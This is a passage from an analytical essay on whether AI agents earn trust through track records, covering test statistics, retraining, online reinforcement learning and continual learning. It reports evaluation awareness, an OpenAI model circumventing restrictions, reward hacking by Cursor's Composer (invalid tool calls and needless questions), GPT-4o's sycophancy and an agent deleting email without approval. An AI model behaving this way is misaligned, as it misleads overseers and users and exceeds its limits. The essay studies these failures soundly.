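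An agent with dangerous powers may rarely use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million agent actions made through the company's public interface for developers. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though this figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions. If 3,000 actions by the coding agent had the same mix, 24 of them would be irreversible. Even if none of those 24 failed, the true failure rate for irreversible actions, which matter most, could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

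If the 3,000 tasks are 30 kinds of job done 100 times each, the successes are not independent. For a fault that depends on the kind of job, the company has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, so the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

A record from old conditions is still some evidence of how a system will perform in new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) presents a cautious method for reusing evidence about self-driving vehicles when their operating conditions change. In its numerical example, the assessors begin with 80 per cent confidence in the vehicle. If it then completes 200 scenarios without failure in the new conditions, their confidence rises to 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9 per cent. Beyond that, more driving in the old conditions would add very little, while more in the new ones would have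 a larger effect. The new conditions in this example were gentler than the old, with adverse scenarios making up 9 per cent of the total instead of 14, whereas promotions mostly move a model into harsher conditions.

It makes sense to start a separate record for each newly permitted kind of action. Before the company lets the agent change the production database, the agent could write changes for an engineer to run. The company would then see a few hundred of the relevant decisions without bearing their consequences. However, the agent may learn from its instructions that an engineer will check everything first, and this may affect its decisions.

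### Conduct that depends on being watched

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it has detected that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. In the second case, the test makes the model look more dangerous than it would be in use.

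In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental OpenAI training run. The rise happened while the weights were changing, so a longer trial of a frozen snapshot would not raise evaluation awareness further.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document about a third-party evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Larger models also seem more aware of tests.

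Counting such remarks probably misses part of the problem. The same paper reports that all the models distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment in at least some of their layers, the successive stages of processing in a network, so a model could carry this information without putting it into words. A model that does remark on a test may also behave exactly as it would have otherwise. To find out whether awareness changes behavior, evaluators have to add and remove the clues and compare what the model does.

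A record of real work has an advantage here over tests, because the repositories, users and deadlines are real. The company can also keep any mention of review out of the agent's input. The senior engineer would read the logs afterwards, and the instructions would be identical before and after the promotion. Hiding the review would be harder with a human employee, who might hear about the monitoring from a colleague.

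Low stakes are harder to disguise. A practice database with ten invented customers doesn't look much like a real one with a million, and no sensible company would give a model the real one just to test it. The company can make the practice database more realistic, but it can't be sure it has removed every clue that the stakes are low.

### Identical copies

A company can pool the records of identical copies of a model. If the set-ups and the mix of tasks are the same, 3,000 copies that each do one task give as much evidence about the model as one copy that does 3,000. When ten engineers each complete 300 tasks without a problem, the company learns about its engineers in general, but much less about any one of them.

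Pooling is especially useful for rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. One copy would almost never reveal such a fault, but 5,000 copies would between them run into it about once a year. Engineers have learned that some complex products are extremely reliable by observing many copies in use. American telephone switches, for instance, reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year.

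Identical copies have identical faults, so they can all fail together. On 15 January 1990, a fault in software that AT&T's switches shared caused a large outage on its network. The coding agent's 100 failures a day were an average, and they might not be evenly spread. There might be none for months, then thousands in an afternoon when a popular software library changes the wording of an error message. Ten engineers could all misread the new message too, but they would be less likely to misread it in the same way.

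This also limits what a company gains by having a second copy check the first one's work. If the agent failed once in 1,000 tasks and the checker independently missed errors at the same rate, an error would get past both only once in a million tasks. Engineers have tried a similar approach in conventional software, with separate teams writing versions of the same program. Experiments found that the combination was more reliable than a single version, but much less so than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are hard, and versions by different teams tend to fail on the same ones. Two copies of one model have even more in common than two such versions.

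### Repeated tests and recurring mistakes

Freezing also lets the company repeat its tests. It can give the agent the same task 1,000 times, then change one sentence in the instructions and run it 1,000 more times. It can also test how the agent might behave after a promotion by telling a copy in an isolated environment that nobody reviews its work. If the company also resets any stored notes, every run starts afresh, whereas a human job candidate would remember earlier interviews.

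With cheap computing, the agent might get through 300,000 simulated tasks quickly, and the statistical limit would fall accordingly. Looking back on their earlier work in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can establish by testing. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the testing equipment works properly and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure. With a language model, there is also doubt about whether it treats simulated tasks like real ones.

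The drawback of a fixed model is that it repeats its mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that keeps making the same mistake in a customer's code after the customer has corrected it a hundred times. The company has to put the correction in the instructions or in an automatic check instead.

That repairs the agent, but it also changes the set-up the record depends on. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. So a company can have a long record of a system with known faults or a shorter record of one it has tried to improve. I think most companies should choose the second, because a fault left in place can cause the same outage again.

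Further repairs bring smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini report figures from tests of a command and control system, during which engineers removed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and matters less. A company that improves its agent's instructions after each failure will probably see the same pattern.

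### When the user is the one who learns

People change as they work with a frozen model, so some of what looks like an agent earning trust may be a change in its users. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users had to approve each action by default but could switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent.

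Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. If Anthropic is right, experienced users have learned where the agent needs help, so they can work better with it even though the model has learned nothing, and giving the agent more freedom may be reasonable.

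The model changed during the study, as Anthropic released new versions and kept improving the product. Still, the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without the jumps one would expect if better models were the whole explanation. Users may have been gaining trust, attempting bigger tasks, or both. Some will also have changed the default setting because it annoyed them.

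A cleaner comparison would be between new and experienced users of the same snapshot in the same week. If the experienced users gave it more freedom, the difference would come from the users and their tasks. Even then, the users might not have learned to trust the agent, since people who distrust it are likely to give up long before their 750th session. The study therefore makes it plausible that users come to trust an unchanged model more, but doesn't isolate the effect.

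Users can also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and at some point saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

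Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Outside the experiment, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But the decline over a session is plausible, because people can become less attentive when they click through a long series of warnings.

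Imperfect detection also affects the record itself, because "no failures" has so far meant that reviewers found none. If reviewers catch only a fraction *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*d* × *n*). At the testers' average detection rate of 13.6 per cent, the limit after 3,000 tasks with no failures found is about 0.7 per cent. If reviewers catch only 5 per cent of failures, the limit is 2 per cent, or 2,000 failures a day at the larger scale. Careful code reviewers should do better than that, and some failures, such as a deleted table, will be noticed without review. The company can estimate *d* by occasionally planting known faults in the agent's work and counting how many its reviewers catch.

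## Retraining on deployment experience, and who has learned from it

Developers, like users, can learn from a frozen model's work. A developer may see the same sessions, corrections and failures as the users, and can train the next version on them. Suppose the developer of the coding agent's model does this, and the company switches to the new version six months later. The agent stops making a mistake that the company's reviewers had corrected dozens of times. The old snapshot learned nothing, which is consistent with the thesis, but the reviewers' corrections helped improve the version that replaced it.

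The company may want to treat the new version as its old agent with more experience and let it keep the old version's permissions. Whether that makes sense depends on how experience gets from one version to the next and who decides what the next version learns from that experience.

### Which experience reaches the next version

The reviewers' corrections would often not be used in retraining. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train future Claude models on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allowed it. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), the company keeps these users' data for five years, and the policy doesn't cover services under commercial terms. OpenAI and Google already trained on chats unless users opted out, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*.

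A hobbyist's corrections may help train the next Claude, but when a company with a commercial contract reviews its agent's work for a month, those reviews normally aren't added to the training data. A junior engineer would learn from such reviews whatever the terms of her employment.

A consumer who has let Anthropic train on her chats can later keep them out of future training runs, but they stay in runs that have already started and in models already trained. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also makes an exception for conversations that the company flags for safety review, which it may use to train the models that help it enforce its usage policy.

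Developers can also learn from a failure without training on the transcript. They can read about it, write a test that reproduces it, and train the model on examples they made up. OpenAI seems to have done something close to this in 2026, after a model misbehaved inside the company.

### A model that OpenAI suspended and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI at first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. Earlier models had usually given up and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and in some sessions it got round it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access.

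During the pause, engineers turned the failures into new tests. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user.

The engineers also trained the model further. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and it reports that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It says it strengthened the model before restoring access, so the weights staff got back were different from the ones they had used before. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts the two as the same version.

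This resembles suspending an employee, sending her on a course and taking her back under supervision. It is a kind of shaping, because experience in use led to a lasting change in the weights. But the experience reached the model only through people, who decided which failures mattered, what had caused them and what to train. If they had blamed forgotten instructions when the cause was something else, they would have taught the model the wrong lesson.

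It is hard to say how much the training achieved. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones to be low-severity. The model was evidently still attempting some of these actions, so the replay is better evidence about the monitor than about the retraining.

OpenAI had also seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access, but it gives no count of sessions, and access was still limited. Both the model and the monitoring had changed, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

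### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had let users' reactions affect a model more directly. It launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each update involved new post-training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained model on good example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

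An invented example shows how a useful signal can do harm. Suppose training scores each answer by (1 − *s*) × *M* + *s* × *U*, where *M* is the score from the main reward signal, *U* is the score from user ratings, and *s* is the weight given to user ratings. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 on *M* and 0.5 on *U*, while a flattering one gets 0.6 on *M* and 0.9 on *U*. The frank answer has the higher total score as long as *s* is below one third. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even though the frank answer still scores higher on *M*.

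OpenAI thinks the real update went wrong in roughly this way, because the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The diagnosis is tentative because the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that changes which had each looked beneficial caused the problem in combination. It reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

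In OpenAI's usual pre-release checks, the model generally scored well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the model.

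The A/B test had much the same weakness as the training because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. Training had pushed the model towards answers that please people, and the test then partly measured whether people were pleased.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. To limit the damage quickly, they changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the earlier notation, the new prompt changed *x* and restoring the previous version changed *w*.

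OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Someone who used GPT-4o every day that month would have talked to the earlier version, then the updated one, then the earlier one again, all under the same name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates, test for sycophancy, and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

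### Cursor's training on live use

Months could pass between OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, but Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, releases new weights for its Tab model several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor knows a great deal about which suggestions people want.

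Bad suggestions distract people, so Tab also has to predict when to show nothing. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

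Cursor adjusts the weights with a method called policy gradient. For each suggestion *y* that Tab made on input *x*, the method computes the small change in the weights *w* that would have made that suggestion more probable, then multiplies the change by the reward *R*. The weights move in that direction if the user accepted the suggestion and in the opposite direction if the user rejected it. The average over many suggestions, E[*R* × ∇ log P(*y* | *x*, *w*)], is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest.

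This average is correct only if the suggestions came from the weights that Cursor is adjusting. After one update, the old suggestions are from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new weights to find out how users respond to them. In 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours. Cursor therefore releases Tab repeatedly during training, whereas most developers release a model after they finish training it.

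Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If that means 1.28 times the old rate, users accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar loop for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved during training, for significant declines in performance. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.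 Each round takes about five hours.

This method is attractive because developers do not have to simulate the user. They can build a realistic imitation of a computer for a coding model to practise on, but the person directing the work is much harder to imitate.

Cursor measured the gains for one version, Composer 1.5, in A/B tests. It reports that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, that users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and that latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor was testing its own product and gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The two measures of quality improved only slightly, and the larger gain in speed is not evidence that Composer became more careful.

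### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also produced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. Composer sends tool calls when it needs to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. A failed task brought a negative reward and a discarded example brought none, so Composer began to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

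Cursor had thrown away the examples with broken calls, so training presumably never rewarded those calls directly. But training made failed attempts less probable, and some of that probability shifted to broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other case was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want it to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking more than it needed to. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

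Anyone judging Composer by its record could easily have misread those questions. Hospital supervisors look for trainees who know their limits and ask for help. A company that saw its coding agent ask more often before risky edits would probably conclude that the agent was becoming more careful, and might give it more freedom. The logs would not show that the questions came from a gap in the reward.

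Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when the work isn't done. Both of Cursor's cases fit this argument reasonably well, because users didn't get edits they had asked for.

The argument is weaker for faults that users like or don't notice. GPT-4o's users liked its flattery, at least in the short A/B test. If a programmer accepts an edit with a security hole, the edit may stay in the codebase for years, and a reward based on kept edits would count it as a success. When reviewers catch only a fraction *d* of a frozen model's failures, the rest are missing from its record. In live training, the missed failures can also make similar ones more likely.

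### Learning from one customer

Composer's weights change in response to its users as a group. One reviewer's objection is a tiny part of a batch of billions of tokens, and the resulting checkpoint isn't specific to her company. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. That would make Composer more like the junior engineer, who learns from her own reviewers.

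As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from an individual's use. In October, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* described model weights as static after release and predicted that AI companies would eventually release models that learn during use.

Elon Musk's xAI may have come closest, with Grok 4.20. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed in March that the model was getting weekly upgrades, and AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of collecting user feedback, adapting the model and running an A/B test before release. Neither is a strong source. Even if both are right, these updates pooled feedback from many users, as Cursor's do.

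Smaller companies are going further with open models, whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Trajectory, an 18-employee start-up whose platform retrains such models on feedback from a customer's applications. One client, Harvey, uses it to train models to analyse contracts. Trajectory's founders say people stay in control of the training.

A preprint from the same month went further by having a model change its own weights. Researchers at six American universities gave an open model access to its weights and some graded maths problems, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In the best session, the model's edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of eight reported sessions, the model ended up withdrawing its edit, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The researchers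 want a person to approve every model made this way.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates a trust problem, because companies would first need good answers about forgetting, poisoned data, auditing and rollback. It predicts that companies will adopt such updates first in high-volume work with clear feedback. Cursor's products fit that description well.

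### What the company is trusting

When a new version arrives, the company has to decide what exactly it trusted. The strictest answer is the weights, since they and the inputs produced the track record. GPT-4o's rollback shows why this view is appealing. When OpenAI restored the previous version, that version's record counted again because its weights were the same.

Trust in the weights alone can hardly accumulate, though, if they keep changing. A new Composer checkpoint every five hours would mean up to 144 in a month, so a company that gave Composer 3,000 tasks that month would have results from about 21 per checkpoint, too few to justify promoting any of them. Judging each checkpoint separately also ignores relevant evidence from earlier ones, because a checkpoint that differs from the last by one small adjustment will probably behave much like it.

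The company could instead trust the series of versions. This is more like trusting a person, because the series changes as a result of its work, whereas no single version does.

A retrained model may have much less in common with its predecessor than an engineer has with herself a year ago. The engineer remembers the build she broke, knows what she promised her manager and can explain what she now does differently. Retraining can remove a bad tendency without giving the new model any memory of the mistake, knowledge of its predecessor's commitments or ability to explain what changed.

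A successor can also lack its predecessor's merits. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the commentator thezvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion, and OpenAI's decision about the previous version is better evidence. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI therefore held back the version that followed GPT-6 Astra, however good GPT-6 Astra's record was.

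Trust in the developer can outlast any one version of a model, since the developer chooses the rewards, runs the tests and decides what to release. Human ideas about trust also fit a developer better than a set of weights. A developer has a reputation to protect, like the manager in Holmström's model, and it can make promises and answer for breaking them. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI publicly explained what its tests had missed and admitted that releasing the update had been a mistake. A customer who read that might reasonably have trusted OpenAI's honesty more but its judgement less.

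A developer's record is short, however, because it counts releases rather than tasks. If a developer has made five updates and none has gone wrong, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of bad updates is about 45 per cent, by the same calculation as for the coding agent's tasks. Cursor releases far more often, but each checkpoint keeps most of what was in the last, so 100 good ones in a row are much weaker evidence than 100 independent successes.

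The developer can change too. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, had acquired Cursor by July 2026, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5. A customer who trusted Cursor's judgement about what to reward now had to consider the new owner's judgement as well.

The weights should probably count most in a decision about permissions. If the company gives the new version access to the production database, that snapshot, with its instructions and tools, will determine whether the table of customer records gets deleted. The developer's track record can help the company decide how much new evidence to ask for before granting access. The shared name should count for very little, because the developer can give it to any model.

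## What an agent that learns on the job would add

Suppose the company lets its coding agent email clients when it fixes a bug they reported. One client is disputing its contract, and its lawyers have asked that every message go through the account manager. Nobody has written this down, because everyone in the office knows it. The agent emails the client, and the account manager tells the agent never to email this client directly.

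A junior engineer would probably need to be told only once. The agent's developer is unlikely to train the next version on this one remark, and even if it did, the new version might arrive after the dispute had ended. An agent that learned on the job could learn directly from the account manager's correction.

### The argument from unwritten norms

One can argue from cases like this that only a system that learns can become trustworthy in the way a newcomer does. Many of a workplace's norms are local and unwritten, and people learn them on the job from colleagues' corrections. A system that can't retain corrections will repeat its mistakes, however capable it is.

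Patel (2025), a podcast host, reached a similar view from experience. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong.

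Patel's saxophone comparison doesn't fit many workplace norms, because playing the saxophone is a physical skill. Unwritten rules can be easy to write down, as the account manager did in five words. A language model also already has many general norms from its training, such as not forwarding one client's contract to another. The comparison works better for matters of taste, like how blunt to be with a particular colleague. But a company can't easily write down all its norms in advance, because it often won't notice that it has one until somebody breaks it.

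People also learn norms without being corrected. Lave found that apprentices received little praise or blame, and a new engineer who saw that all mail to this client went through one person might never make the mistake. When colleagues do correct her, they usually give a reason, and she can ask which rule they meant. Reinforcement learning may give the agent only a number. A reward of −1 for its email is consistent with a rule against emailing this client, emailing any client, or sending email that the account manager will see.

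In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this difference is fundamental. He guessed that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. In his view, AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Working out why something went wrong is one way to learn more from a single example. If Greenblatt is right, the missing reasons are a serious problem for crude reward training but not for every learning agent.

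Who teaches the agent also matters. Suppose the sales team gives the agent +1 for emailing clients directly, because it's quick, and the legal team gives it −1. If sales supplies a fraction *q* of the feedback, the average reward for a direct email is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. When 70 per cent of the feedback comes from sales, the average is 0.4, so training makes direct emails more likely. Training can separate the two norms if the agent's input shows which one applies and there are enough examples of each. But the amount of feedback is a bad measure of authority, because one lawyer's feedback on a legal matter should outweigh that of twenty salespeople.

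Finally, a notes file may be enough, as it was for the coding agent's rule about billing. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi's reply to Patel, suggests that memory, small trainable additions to the weights and occasional fine-tuning can probably handle the kind of preferences Patel means, though they don't allow radical changes.

Patel thinks text summaries will lose too much information outside software engineering, and he has seen them fail even there. When a session grows long, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel reports that Claude Code would then often undo an improvement they had made together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

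Compaction may also have caused an accident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, Fortune reported (Goldman, 2026). In her real inbox, the agent deleted her email without asking, and she had to run to the computer to deal with it. Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction (quoted in Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). She had also been removing instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one, so the cause isn't certain.

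The argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. An agent must retain corrections to learn the norms of a particular workplace, but it may be able to keep them in a text file. Whether a text file is good enough depends on how well the agent applies the corrections later.

### One correction in three systems

The account manager's rule would have different effects in a frozen model without notes, a frozen model with notes, and a model with online updates.

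| System | What it retains | How the rule generalises | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, no notes | The correction, until the session ends | It may also avoid messaging the client in that session | The whole correction, once a new session starts |
| Frozen model with notes | The words in the file | It depends on the wording and on how the model reads it | The reason for the rule, or the note itself |
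| Model with online updates | A changed tendency, even without a note | It depends on the examples used in training | The rule, after later updates, or unrelated skills and refusals |

A frozen model without notes is as likely to send a direct email in the next session as it was before the correction. The company can block the client's address in its email software, which stops these emails whatever the model does, but the agent could still contact the client through a chat program.

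An agent that keeps notes could write "Never email this client directly." It might then send the client a chat message instead, or follow the rule for years after the dispute has ended. A better note would include the reason and the name of the account manager. A capable model could then work out that chat messages are also a problem and that the rule should eventually lapse.

An agent can also apply a correction too widely. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback meant for some situations only, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss. It compared the model's answers before and after the feedback. A score of 1 meant the model followed the feedback much better than before. A second score, ideally 0, measured how much its answers changed where the feedback didn't apply.

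When the prompt included the feedback and an instruction to apply it selectively, the model scored 0.68 where the feedback applied, but its answers still changed by 0.50 where it didn't. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback was relevant cut the unwanted change to 0.25, but the score where the feedback applied fell to 0.40.

Training the feedback into the weights could be worse. With a standard method that used only examples where the feedback applied, the model scored 0.33 on relevant requests and changed by 0.52 on the others. Stephan and colleagues therefore added two kinds of counterexample. For the client rule, training would include requests to write to this client, where the behaviour should change. It would also include near misses, such as an email to a different client, and unrelated requests, such as repairing a test. The quantity that training minimises is

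*L* = *L*(relevant) + *λ*₁ × *L*(unrelated) + *λ*₂ × *L*(near miss).

The first term falls as the model comes to prefer answers that follow the feedback. The other two, weighted by *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, rise if the model moves away from its original answers to requests the feedback doesn't cover. This method scored 0.56 where the feedback applied, with an unwanted change of 0.15.

The experiment only approximates a live update, because it trained the model offline on examples that GPT-4 had largely invented. GPT-4 also did most of the scoring. Newer models are probably much better at telling when an instruction applies, so the scores matter less than the problem they illustrate, which is that a single complaint doesn't establish which situations it covers and someone has to supply those limits.

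Stephan and colleagues stored each piece of feedback in a separate removable layer of weights. For ten pairs of layers, combining the two worked about as well as using each alone. A company might therefore be able to remove the client rule when the dispute ends, much as it would delete a note. This is promising, but the test combined only two corrections at a time, far fewer than an engineer picks up in a year.

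### The case for learning that never stops

The client rule also illustrates a problem with freezing a model. The agent's habit of emailing clients became a mistake on the day the dispute began, although the agent had not changed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual because of changes like this.

They describe an agent by its learning rule, which selects a policy, or way of choosing actions, based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. An agent stops learning when the rule settles on one policy for good. A problem requires continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. A checkers program can stop, because researchers have solved the game and further learning won't improve its results. But Behdin and colleagues think that in most real deployments, the world is too complicated for the agent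 to find the best policy with its memory, data and computing power. They say that if the agent still receives a reward signal showing how well it is doing, it should keep learning from it.

They identify four sources of change after release. The agent's own actions can change its situation, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Conditions can change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or wear in a machine. People can change the goal, for instance when a regulator adds a safety requirement. The agent will also meet combinations of events that never came up in training.

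Their main industrial examples are Cursor Tab, whose suggestions programmers accepted more often after live training, and the ride service Lyft. Lyft chooses a driver for each passenger, and every choice moves a driver, which changes the options for the next passenger. In 2021 it introduced a system that kept updating its estimates from the results of its matches. Lyft's researchers tested the system by alternating between matching policies in live service. They reported that it let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and raised annual revenue by over $30 million. They also admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

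Robots are a third example. A policy trained in simulation often fails on a real machine, where friction and lighting are different and the parts wear out. Behdin and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. An agent had to swing a rod upright and keep it there, and it got more reward the closer it came. Over 250,000 steps, they saved a copy of the agent's policy every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. The later frozen copies did as well as the learning agent on an ordinary pendulum, but on the rusting one they got worse while the learning agent kept up, because they hadn't learned to push hard enough.

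### Whether a frozen policy is safer

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies are not safer, because a fixed policy either degrades as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They also cite research on safe reinforcement learning as evidence that adaptation is necessary for safety.

They are right that freezing a model doesn't keep a deployment safe, as the client rule shows. But they haven't shown that a learning agent would be safer. Cursor measured which suggestions people accepted, and Lyft measured rides, waiting times and revenue, all of which are measures of performance, not safety. Lyft's system also matched drivers with passengers, so it could do only limited damage, while a coding agent with access to a production database can do much more. Research on safe reinforcement learning exists partly because agents can cause harm while learning, so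 it doesn't clearly favour either side.

The rusting pendulum is a favourable case because its reward continues to measure exactly what the experimenters want. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument applies only where a trustworthy reward signal exists, but they count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings were a similar signal, and OpenAI thinks they helped make the model sycophantic. Safety failures are also often rare or slow to appear. The lawyers might complain about the agent's email three weeks later, by which time the agent would have collected hundreds of good ratings for quick replies.

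There is less disagreement about updating than the paper's thesis suggests. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining can count as continual learning. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, and would prefer the agent to decide when and how to update. Giving the agent this control is the hardest part of their proposal to accept on safety grounds, because human control over updates gives someone a chance to test a change before it reaches users. They also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learning agent behaves unexpectedly. A fallback is only useful if its behaviour is well known, which is a good reason to keep a frozen snapshot.

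For an agent with broad permissions, a frozen model that people regularly retest and replace therefore seems safer at present than one that updates itself. The case for continual learning is stronger for narrow systems like Lyft's, where feedback is frequent and mistakes do little harm.

### Why current systems do not manage their own learning

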